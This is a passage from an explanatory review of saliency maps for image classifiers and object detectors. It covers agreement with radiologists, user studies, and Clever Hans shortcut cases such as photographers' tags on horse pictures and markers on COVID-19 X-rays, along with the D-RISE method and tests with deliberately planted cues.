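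Some studies use a more lenient measure, the hit rate, which is the share of maps whose hottest point is inside the outline. The map of the sheep's face would count as a hit, but the map of the grass would still be a miss, even though it is correct.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, used both measures to compare seven saliency methods with radiologists. They trained networks to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 26.6% lower than the three radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

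The gap varied widely by condition. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The radiologists did not agree perfectly either, and their highest average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why a poor score is hard to interpret. The network scored 0.969 at detecting them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but Grad-CAM's average IoU for them was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels across. A map that coarse cannot trace a thin tube, even if the network relies on the tube. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this low resolution explains much of the poor performance, though it does not account for the hottest point so often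 lying outside the outline.

They admit that their comparison cannot show whether the maps or the networks are at fault. The network may rely on something irrelevant and the map may show this correctly, which is what saliency maps are for. Or the network may be sound and the map wrong, in which case a hospital might reject a good model. Both could also be wrong. High agreement is ambiguous too, because a network could rely on a printed marker while its map wrongly highlights the lung.

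The study shows that a doctor who wants to know where the disease is would usually do better to ask another radiologist than to look at the heat map, but it does not measure faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues also found more overlap when the network was more confident, and suggest that saliency maps could be safer to use in those cases. The maps may then be safer for locating disease, but they do not necessarily describe the network more accurately. *MedicalPatchNet* uses the same radiologists' outlines and describes what it measures more accurately, as "localization performance".

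Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, accept this distinction from the start. They ask whether saliency maps can replace hand-drawn outlines when researchers train programs to separate objects from their surroundings. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the average IoU with the true outline was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for a version of SHAP. LIME and SHAP often put 30% or more of their highlighted area outside the object. Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% of the object on average. (For one map and one outline, IoU can never exceed coverage, so the two Grad-CAM figures must come from different outlines, thresholds or ways of averaging.)

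These results show that the maps outline objects incompletely, but that doesn't make them bad explanations. As Somani and Prasad say, a map can be faithful to the classifier and still miss most of the object. The maps were also useful as hints. When the researchers combined several of them and passed the result to SAM2, a program that finds the boundaries of objects, the outlines were almost as good as those from a system trained on complete outlines (78.4% against 79.4%). This was mostly due to SAM2, which could already complete an object from a few points.

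### Do maps help people predict what a model will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input, and many user studies test whether people can. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed 64 people with a technical background 14 photographs and asked whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each. Each photograph appeared beside 12 similar images from the network's training data, with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 images, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

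Participants who saw the maps predicted slightly more of the answers correctly (60.7%, compared with 55.1% for the others; $p = 0.045$), and the maps accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants. The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features named by those with maps were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% for those without. The maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in this case. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. A saliency map can't easily show that a network responds to the contrast or lighting of the whole image, so it may lead people to neglect such causes.

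Knowing which features matter is not enough to predict an answer, because people also need to know how much each feature matters and how they combine. Participants in both groups were especially poor at predicting mistakes. They correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it found an animal that was not there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of mistake, apparently for the participants who saw maps.) The overall percentages also depend on the choice of photographs. Always answering "yes" would have scored 71%, while assuming that the network was always right would have scored 43%.

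Nguyen and colleagues instead showed 320 members of the public a photograph, a classifier's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. Some participants also saw a heat map or three similar training images. One kind of heat map came from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. Two thirds of the classifier's answers were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photograph to cause an error. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

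| Shown besides the answer and its confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the pixels that best preserve the answer | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object, found without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

For everyday categories, the three heat maps did not differ significantly. For dog breeds, people performed significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. They also performed slightly worse with Grad-CAM, but that decline was not significant, so the paper's general statement that heat maps hurt performance on dogs is too strong.

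Heat maps looked more useful when the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. For everyday categories, the classifier alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw its confidence reached 84.8%, and people with the best heat map reached 88.8%. All three heat maps improved accuracy by about 6 to 8 points over the classifier alone, including the one made without the classifier. People cannot have learned how the classifier works from that map, but it may have helped simply by drawing their attention to the object they had to judge.

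On unaltered photographs of dogs, people with heat maps were less accurate than the classifier (81.1%), probably because most of them did not know the breeds. With three similar training images, they reached 82.9%.

The study gives another reason not to judge maps by human outlines. For Grad-CAM on everyday categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and a map's overlap (IoU) with a box around the object was only 0.22. In the other comparisons, the correlations for IoU and similar measures were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged the answer correctly even when the map missed most of the object, because they could see the object for themselves.

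### From single predictions to the whole system

In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two kinds of understanding separately in one experiment. Their 68 participants learned about YOLOv5s, a fast object detector, from unusual street scenes. Everyone saw which vehicles the detector had found, which it had missed and where it had reported one by mistake. One group also saw saliency maps. Before and after training, participants predicted what the detector would find in new scenes. They also judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output.

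After the training, participants were better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering part of a vehicle. The change accounted for about 18% of the relevant variation in the first task and 10% in the second. The group with maps improved no more than the group without them. Neither group became better at telling which vehicles the detector would miss, which is a serious gap for anyone relying on it in traffic. Saliency maps help little here because they typically have nothing to highlight for an object that the detector did not report.

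The researchers also used the participants' predictions to estimate how well participants thought the detector performed overall. Before the training, participants seemed to assume that it would perform much as they did. Afterwards, they moved away from this assumption, but their estimates were no closer to the detector's real performance. Qi and colleagues call this an illusory sense of understanding the system.

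Qi and colleagues think the maps added nothing because people already looked at the features the detector used. When they turned the participants' eye movements into heat maps and ran a deletion test, these were about as faithful as the computed saliency maps. That explanation may not apply to a detector that relies on something people would ignore. The experiment was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it might have missed a small benefit. Qi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yang and colleagues in which maps did help people predict an image classifier's answers more accurately. People expected the classifier to answer as they would, and the maps helped them correct this expectation.

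Photographs make such results hard to interpret because people can often answer from what they already know. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by using artificial curves that meant nothing to their 200 participants. A simulated AI sorted the curves into two classes by a rule the researchers had chosen. Participants saw part of each curve highlighted. Depending on their group, the highlight overlapped by 100, 85, 70 or 55% with the part that decided the class. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 more.

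Participants were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So explanations do not have to be perfect to be useful, and small differences between methods on a faithfulness benchmark may not matter to users. But even with completely correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

Some participants predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People, like surrogate models, can make good predictions without having found the right rule.

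Some user studies don't even test whether people can predict what the model will do. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to name the object in a picture from a heat map and the part of the picture it left visible. This measures how easy the map is to read, so a map that outlined the object without using the model might do very well. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Baer and colleagues also collected ratings, and found that the ratings were related to how well people predicted the AI only when the explanations were completely correct. Users of a real network rarely know whether its explanations are completely correct.

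## How have saliency maps exposed models that rely on the background?

A saliency map may show an engineer that something is wrong with a model even if it does little to help people predict the model's next answer. For example, the map for "horse" might highlight a line of text in a corner of the image. Researchers have found real faults this way, and the most convincing cases include a check that does not depend on the map. A model with this kind of fault is often called a "Clever Hans". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that Hans was a horse who became a sensation around 1900 because he could supposedly count, when in fact he was reading his master's reactions.

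### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which describes a deliberately flawed classifier for telling wolves from huskies. The researchers chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from one layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. For a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow.

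The researchers tested whether people would notice the fault. They showed ten photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a cue it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten answers, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

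The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without seeing the explanations, so part of the improvement may come from the second look. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so it is unknown whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in that one too.

The same paper includes a text experiment in which the classifier's fault had not been planted. The classifier sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism, partly by using author names and header lines. It was 94.0% accurate on its test set but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of the author names and header words was less accurate on the test set (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). Most people who compared LIME's explanations of the two classifiers picked the one that did better on the web pages, whereas the test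 scores would have led them to pick the other.

### A photographer's tag on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the small patterns in each part of a picture and takes a weighted sum of the results. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6 out of 100 for the network and 80.5 for the older classifier.

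Lapuschkin and colleagues made saliency maps for both models with LRP, which traces a score back through the model to the input. The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's mostly highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing.

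They checked the map by editing the tag out of a horse picture. The older classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the older classifier detected a horse. The meadow may have contributed, but the classifier had not detected a horse in the same picture without the tag.

The tag cannot explain all of this classifier's behaviour, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those pictures came from show-jumping events, and their heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. Parts of a boat that covered the water even counted against "boat", and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

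To measure this tendency, the researchers divided the average heat per pixel outside the boxes around the objects by the average heat per pixel inside them, using only pixels with positive scores $R$:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean of } R \text{ outside the boxes}}{\text{mean of } R \text{ inside the boxes}}$$

The older classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Even when the ratio is low, much of the heat can be in the background, because the background is usually larger than the object's box. If a sheep's box fills 20 of 100 squares and contains 40% of the heat, the ratio is $(0.6/80)/(0.4/20)$, or 0.375, even though 60% of the heat is outside the box.

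The deep network needed square pictures, so the software extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added plain blue strips, and the network learned to use them. The researchers discovered this only when they grouped many saliency maps by similarity, after nobody had noticed it in individual maps. Changing how the software filled the borders then strongly affected the network's output.

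*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found the horse tag again with a different kind of model, which learned to separate the benchmark's horse pictures from ordinary photographs. The model's heat maps highlighted the tags, bars, grids and fences.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says that an explanation of a single picture can be enough to reveal that the model relies on the tag. That is plausible for a tag, because printed text is clearly not part of a horse. When a saliency map highlights the water under a boat, the problem is much easier to overlook.

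### Markers and shoulders in chest X-rays

The most thoroughly checked case is that of the networks that detected COVID-19 from left and right markers on X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee assembled the training data for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in 2021) as other research groups had. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from one US hospital, and the 408 positive ones came from a public collection of images taken from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, could therefore predict the label.

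The researchers used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case X-rays from patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers, the image edges, the outline of the heart and arrows drawn on the images. For one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

Expected Gradients is complete and linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore could not determine from the map alone how the output would respond to a changed marker, and had to change the markers to find out. They write that this kind of method is guaranteed to highlight important pixels and no others, but that guarantee does not cover how the output responds to changes in those pixels.

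They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the predicted odds that the patient has COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divided the predicted odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied them by about a million. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and these swaps almost never had as large an effect.

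The researchers also suspected that the model relied on the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. When they moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the image, the predicted odds of the disease rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images and don't measure the average effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for why the networks lost half their performance at new hospitals. Simpler models did no better, and the networks did no better when an external image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. Even networks trained on positive and negative X-rays from a single region of Spain did badly on outside data.

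The performance that remained at new hospitals may not have come from the lungs. Networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there, and either could be related to the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Other researchers have since found the same weakness without saliency maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. Either could in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but neither could in three datasets that medical professionals had compiled. A review one year into the pandemic found few clinically useful models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names reliance on cues such as patient position and printed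 text as a major reason.

### Faults that pass from one model to many

Many developers now build image models by adding a small classifier to a large network that has already learned to represent images without labels for any particular task. A fault in the large network can then affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and in three other networks.

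These networks turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and two pictures count as similar if the product of their lists is large. To explain a similarity, the researchers divided it among pairs of patches, one from each picture. If $R_{ki}$ is the LRP score of patch $i$ for the $k$-th number in the first list, and $R'_{kj}$ is the same for patch $j$ in the second, the pair contributes

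$$\sum_k R_{ki}\,R'_{kj}$$

PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, represented two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. All its false positives were on images from the same public collection as the positive cases, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 for 10 of the 25 negative images. This 40% error rate is a rough estimate because the sample is small. The text probably caused these errors, but this comparison does not prove it.

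The evidence is stronger for pictures of trucks. CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner of both photographs. When the researchers put the logo on every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of classifiers built on two networks trained without captions barely changed. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, the classifier scored 85.0% even with the logo.

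They also studied a simple program that finds defective products by comparing each photograph with pictures of intact ones. Most of the heat in the saliency map was on the defect, but some was scattered over the background and could easily be dismissed as noise. A further analysis traced the background heat to very fine detail in the image. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images first prevented most of this decline in performance.

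*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported Clever Hans effects in models that look for anomalies, and found at least some cases in every model it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues later said that they were the first to show these effects in models that learn without labels, but the 2020 paper had already done so for anomaly detection.

### Why detectors need a different method

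Most saliency methods explain a single number, and a classifier always has one, such as its score for "sheep". An object detector first proposes many candidate boxes, each with its own position, confidence and class probabilities, and then discards the weak and overlapping ones. If someone covers part of the photograph, the boxes can move or disappear, and it is unclear which new box to compare with the original one. A user may also want to know why a box is where it is, which a map of the class score does not explain.

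*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure of Grad-CAM on the detector YOLOv3, in which one feature map holds the class scores for many boxes at once. When the researchers used Grad-CAM to explain the detection of one person in a group, it highlighted the others too.

Applying classifier methods directly to detectors is more feasible than they thought. *DExT* (2022) computes separate gradient-based maps for the class score and for each of a box's four coordinates, so a user can examine what affects the left edge, for example. These maps require access to the detector's internals.

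### D-RISE step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues propose D-RISE, a method that needs only the detector's input and output. It describes a detection by its box $L$, the confidence $O$ that the box contains any object, and the class probabilities $P$. The user chooses a target detection $d_t$ to explain.

The software first makes random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell is equally likely to be visible or hidden. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which softens the edges, and shifts it by a random amount so the cells' positions vary. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their examples.

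The detector then runs on every masked photograph. For each one, the software compares the target with all the candidate boxes $d_j$ using

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor measures how much the boxes overlap, the second measures how similar their class probabilities are, and the third is the candidate's confidence. Detectors that have no separate confidence score omit the third factor. Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate scores high only if all of them are high. A candidate with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.65. Another candidate overlaps the target box more, at 0.95, but is probably a dog, so its class similarity is 0.1 and it scores less than 0.1.

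The highest score among the candidates becomes the weight $w_i$ of that mask $M_i$, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of all the masks:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

A region gets a high value if the detector tends to find the target when that region is visible.

Suppose that the box and class never change for the sheep detector with the score $\max(a, g)$, so the weight is the score. The photograph has three regions, the animal ($a = 0.9$), the grass ($g = 1.0$) and the sky, which has no effect. Showing or hiding each region gives eight versions of the photograph. Adding the scores of the four versions in which a region is visible gives 3.8 for the animal, 4.0 for the grass and 2.9 for the sky.

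The sky's value is far from zero because the detector often succeeds while the sky happens to be visible. Only the differences between regions matter. The animal's value is 0.9 higher than the sky's, and the grass's value is 1.1 higher than the sky's. This is the same ratio as the 0.45 and 0.55 that LIME returned when it weighted all versions equally.

Because the masks are random, some irrelevant regions will be visible in more successful runs than others, which leaves speckle on the map. Petsiuk and colleagues saw more speckle with finer grids of 30 by 30 cells, which need more masks. Even with 5,000 masks, making the map for one photograph on a fast processor took 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, another common detector. *DExT* criticises D-RISE for being this slow, and because the quality of a map depends on how much computing time the user has.

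### A detector with a planted fault

To test whether D-RISE could reveal a known fault, Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained the object detector YOLOv3 on these images. On photographs without dots, its average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while other classes were unaffected. The dots had therefore affected what the detector learned, although it could still find most of these objects without them.

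When the researchers put a dot on empty background, the detector detected a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. When they moved the dot inside a hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. The average map for all detected hydrants also had a clear hot spot in the top left corner, where the dots had been during training.

In one less clear example, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle with a dot nearby. The paper's text attributes the error to the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle top, but the picture's caption attributes it to the dot. The researchers also knew where to look, and they describe their analysis as retrospective.

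### Missed objects, poor boxes and wrong classes

D-RISE can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed. The user draws a box around the object, gives it a class and asks which regions make the detector's candidates more similar to that box. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the detector had picked up the relevant features but lost the object later, perhaps when it discarded overlapping boxes. A map with no clearly highlighted region would suggest that the detector had never learned to recognise the object. The map is only weak evidence for either interpretation because it does not show the steps inside the detector, and the method requires someone to know already that the object was missed.

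When a detector misplaces a box, the user can make one map for the predicted box and another for the correct box, and subtract them. In one photograph, the predicted box around an umbrella was too long, and the difference between the maps highlighted the handle. The user can make the same comparison when the detector predicts the wrong class. When it mistook a television for a microwave, the map for "microwave" highlighted the things around the television. Petsiuk and colleagues give these as examples and did not, for instance, remove the handle to see whether the box became shorter.

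D-RISE also revealed a use of context that nobody had deliberately introduced. In the saliency maps for "sink", averaged over many photographs, the highlighted area extended above the bounding box. The researchers then realised that COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned to use the tap to detect sinks.

Such cases are exceptions, at least judging by the hottest point of each D-RISE map. Across all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation images, that point was inside the object's box 97% of the time.

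### Three readings of heat on the background

The tap and the photographer's tag are both outside the object, but few people would call relying on the tap a fault. When a saliency map highlights the background, it can reflect a spurious cue, legitimate context or an artefact of the saliency method itself.

| Reading | What usually happens if the background changes | Does the cue hold where people will use the model? | Example |
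|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | The output changes | No | Photographer's tag on horse pictures |
| Legitimate context | The output changes | Usually | Tap above a sink |
| Artefact of the map | The output stays the same | There is no cue | Grad-CAM heat in a strip that the network cannot use |

Saliency maps for object detectors have their own artefacts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, the guided backpropagation maps for Faster R-CNN turned into a checkerboard pattern when the researchers randomised the model's weights. A faint version of that pattern could easily be mistaken for evidence that the detector relies on the background. Coarse maps can also spread heat across the edge of an object. In the horse study, LRP spread each of the older classifier's scores evenly over the patch it came from, so some of the heat beside a horse may be due to the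 horse itself.

Heat on a region can be correct even if covering that region leaves the output unchanged, because the model may also use a second cue. For example, the sheep detector may find more evidence in the animal ($a = 1.0$) than in the grass ($g = 0.9$). Covering the grass leaves the score at 1.0, so heat on the grass would look like a mistake in the map. But covering the animal instead leaves a score of 0.9, and the detector still reports a sheep when only the grass is visible.

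Whether a cue is spurious or legitimate context depends on where people will use the model, so no test of the model alone can tell the two apart. Water is a sensible cue for detecting boats in a harbour, but a model that relies on it would miss boats on trailers in a boatyard.

The earlier saliency map with heat below a train left open whether the network had learned to recognise rails. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives better evidence of this association in CLIP, which tends to label pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object in them is something else. Tracks are useful context in most photographs of trains, but relying on them can cause errors when a person or a cow is standing on the tracks.

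Object detectors still depend heavily on context. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects from COCO photographs onto other natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. In pictures with one object, the number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61%. The detectors mostly failed by reporting nothing. Because pasting an object into a new scene can leave visible traces, the researchers also examined unedited photographs and report the same pattern there.

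Their results also show that detectors did best on backgrounds with a moderate statistical connection to the object, and worse on both the least and the most typical ones, so familiar surroundings did not always help.

Other objects in the background can affect a model's predictions as much as the scenery does. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs of objects beside things they usually appear with, such as a dog with a frisbee, and beside things they rarely appear with, such as a dog with a spoon. Models from five families, including detectors and CLIP-style networks, scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the unusual pairings. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. Photographs of unusual pairings might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also generated artificial scenes with controlled layouts, and they found the gap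 there too.

They then trained models on pictures into which they had pasted objects rarely seen with the ones already there. This narrowed the gap by up to 23 points in the artificial scenes, but by at most 1.6 points in real photographs. Overall accuracy did not fall, so at least some of the models' reliance on objects that usually appear together was unnecessary.

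## How reliably do saliency maps reveal a fault nobody suspected?

The researchers who found the photographer's tag on the horse pictures could confirm their suspicion by editing the tag out of one picture. This test did not depend on whether their other maps were accurate. Showing that a model has no such faults is much harder, because the maps must be accurate wherever a fault could appear, and the images must include some that would expose it.

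*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) examines networks that diagnose skin cancer from photographs. Two networks scored equally well overall, but saliency maps suggested that one had learned to use the dark corners of the pictures. The paper proposes that a map highlighting an irrelevant region could warn a doctor to ignore that prediction, but that a map highlighting the lesion does not show that the network has learned anything medically meaningful.

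Even a completely faithful map can look reassuring if the image doesn't contain the cue, as Delzer and Bender point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so an engineer who checked ten of them at random would see no tag about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). If only one picture in a hundred had a tag, the engineer would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

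Checking more maps also produces more false alarms. Suppose that artefacts make 2% of a sound model's maps look suspicious. An engineer who checks 50 maps then has a 64% chance of seeing at least one suspicious map, so treating one as proof of a fault would mean rejecting most sound models.

### What an alarm is worth

In a hypothetical collection of 100 models, 10 rely on the background. An engineer looks at saliency maps for all 100 models and flags 8 of those 10, but also 27 of the other 90.

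| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the background | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Does not | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 35 flagged models, or 23%, are faulty. Discarding all 35 would throw away 27 sound models. If the engineer instead tests each flagged model by changing the background, 35 tests uncover 8 of the 10 faults. Finding all 10 without maps would take 100 tests.

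Of the 65 unflagged models, 2 are faulty, or about 3%, compared with 10% of the models the engineer started with. That rate may be low enough for software that sorts holiday photographs, but it is a poor basis for approving a model that diagnoses cancer.

These percentages also depend on how common the fault is. Suppose 50 of the 100 models rely on the background and the engineer flags faulty and sound models at the same rates as before. Then 40 of the 55 flagged models are faulty (73%), but so are 10 of the 45 unflagged models (22%). A clean set of maps is therefore much less reassuring, even though the maps are as good as before.

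A suspicious saliency map is no evidence of a fault if sound models produce such maps as often as faulty ones do. Researchers therefore need to know how often each kind of model produces them. A successful discovery, such as that of the snow behind the wolves, provides evidence only about faulty models.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared faulty networks with sound ones. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

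The researchers planted three cues in the training images: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with one class. For example, the networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, and the researchers put the tag on the pre-puberty images. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

To check whether a network really relied on a cue, they defined a spurious score. They take images that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class $j$, add the cue, and count how often the prediction changes to $j$:

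$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[f(x \text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class. If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of other age groups turned 180 of the predictions into "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The score does not depend on any saliency map, so the maps can be checked against it. However, the two thresholds exclude networks that rely on a cue only partly, as the detector trained on dotted hydrants did.

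The researchers then compared maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity on which random speckle scored high in the randomisation tests. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a network that relies on a spurious cue marks only that cue.

Their measure for known cues compares the spurious network's map with this ideal, so a high value is good. For unknown cues, they compare the maps of a spurious and a normal network on images without the cue, and a high value is bad because an engineer would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the cue, and a variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the cue. High values on these two are also bad, since they suggest that the map highlights the cue even when the network does not use it. The table gives the results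 for the hand X-rays.

| Cue and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
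| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the image contained it, and the results for stripes were similar. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map but also did worst on false alarms, probably because it tends to highlight edges, such as those of printed letters.

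The other methods also seemed to mark the tag for normal networks. The gradient's similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for spurious networks and 0.56 for normal ones, a difference small enough that an engineer might miss it. In the dog photographs, the normal networks scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the spurious ones.

Some of this highlighting may be accurate. A spurious score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely changes the predicted class, but the tag may still shift the class scores slightly, and the gradient would reflect that. A map that highlights the tag for this reason is faithful, but it is still a false alarm for an engineer who wants to know whether the tag matters enough to be a fault.

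The maps did poorly on blur. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, without showing that the blur mattered. The size of the failure is uncertain because the paper's appendix has another set of blur results, under undefined labels, that range from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same known-cue comparison.

### Would two sound networks look any more alike?

The values for the tag do not clearly support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods cannot conclusively reveal a cue the user does not know about. For three of the four methods, the unknown-cue similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. The spurious network's maps therefore looked quite different from the normal network's, even on images without a tag.

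The significance of that difference depends on how much the maps of two normal networks differ, because retraining with another random seed changes a network's weights and may change its maps. A similarity of 0.37 between a normal and a spurious network would be a strong warning if two normal networks had a similarity of 0.9, but it would reveal nothing about the fault if they also had a similarity of 0.37. The researchers trained five networks of each kind with different seeds, enough to make this comparison, but they do not report it.

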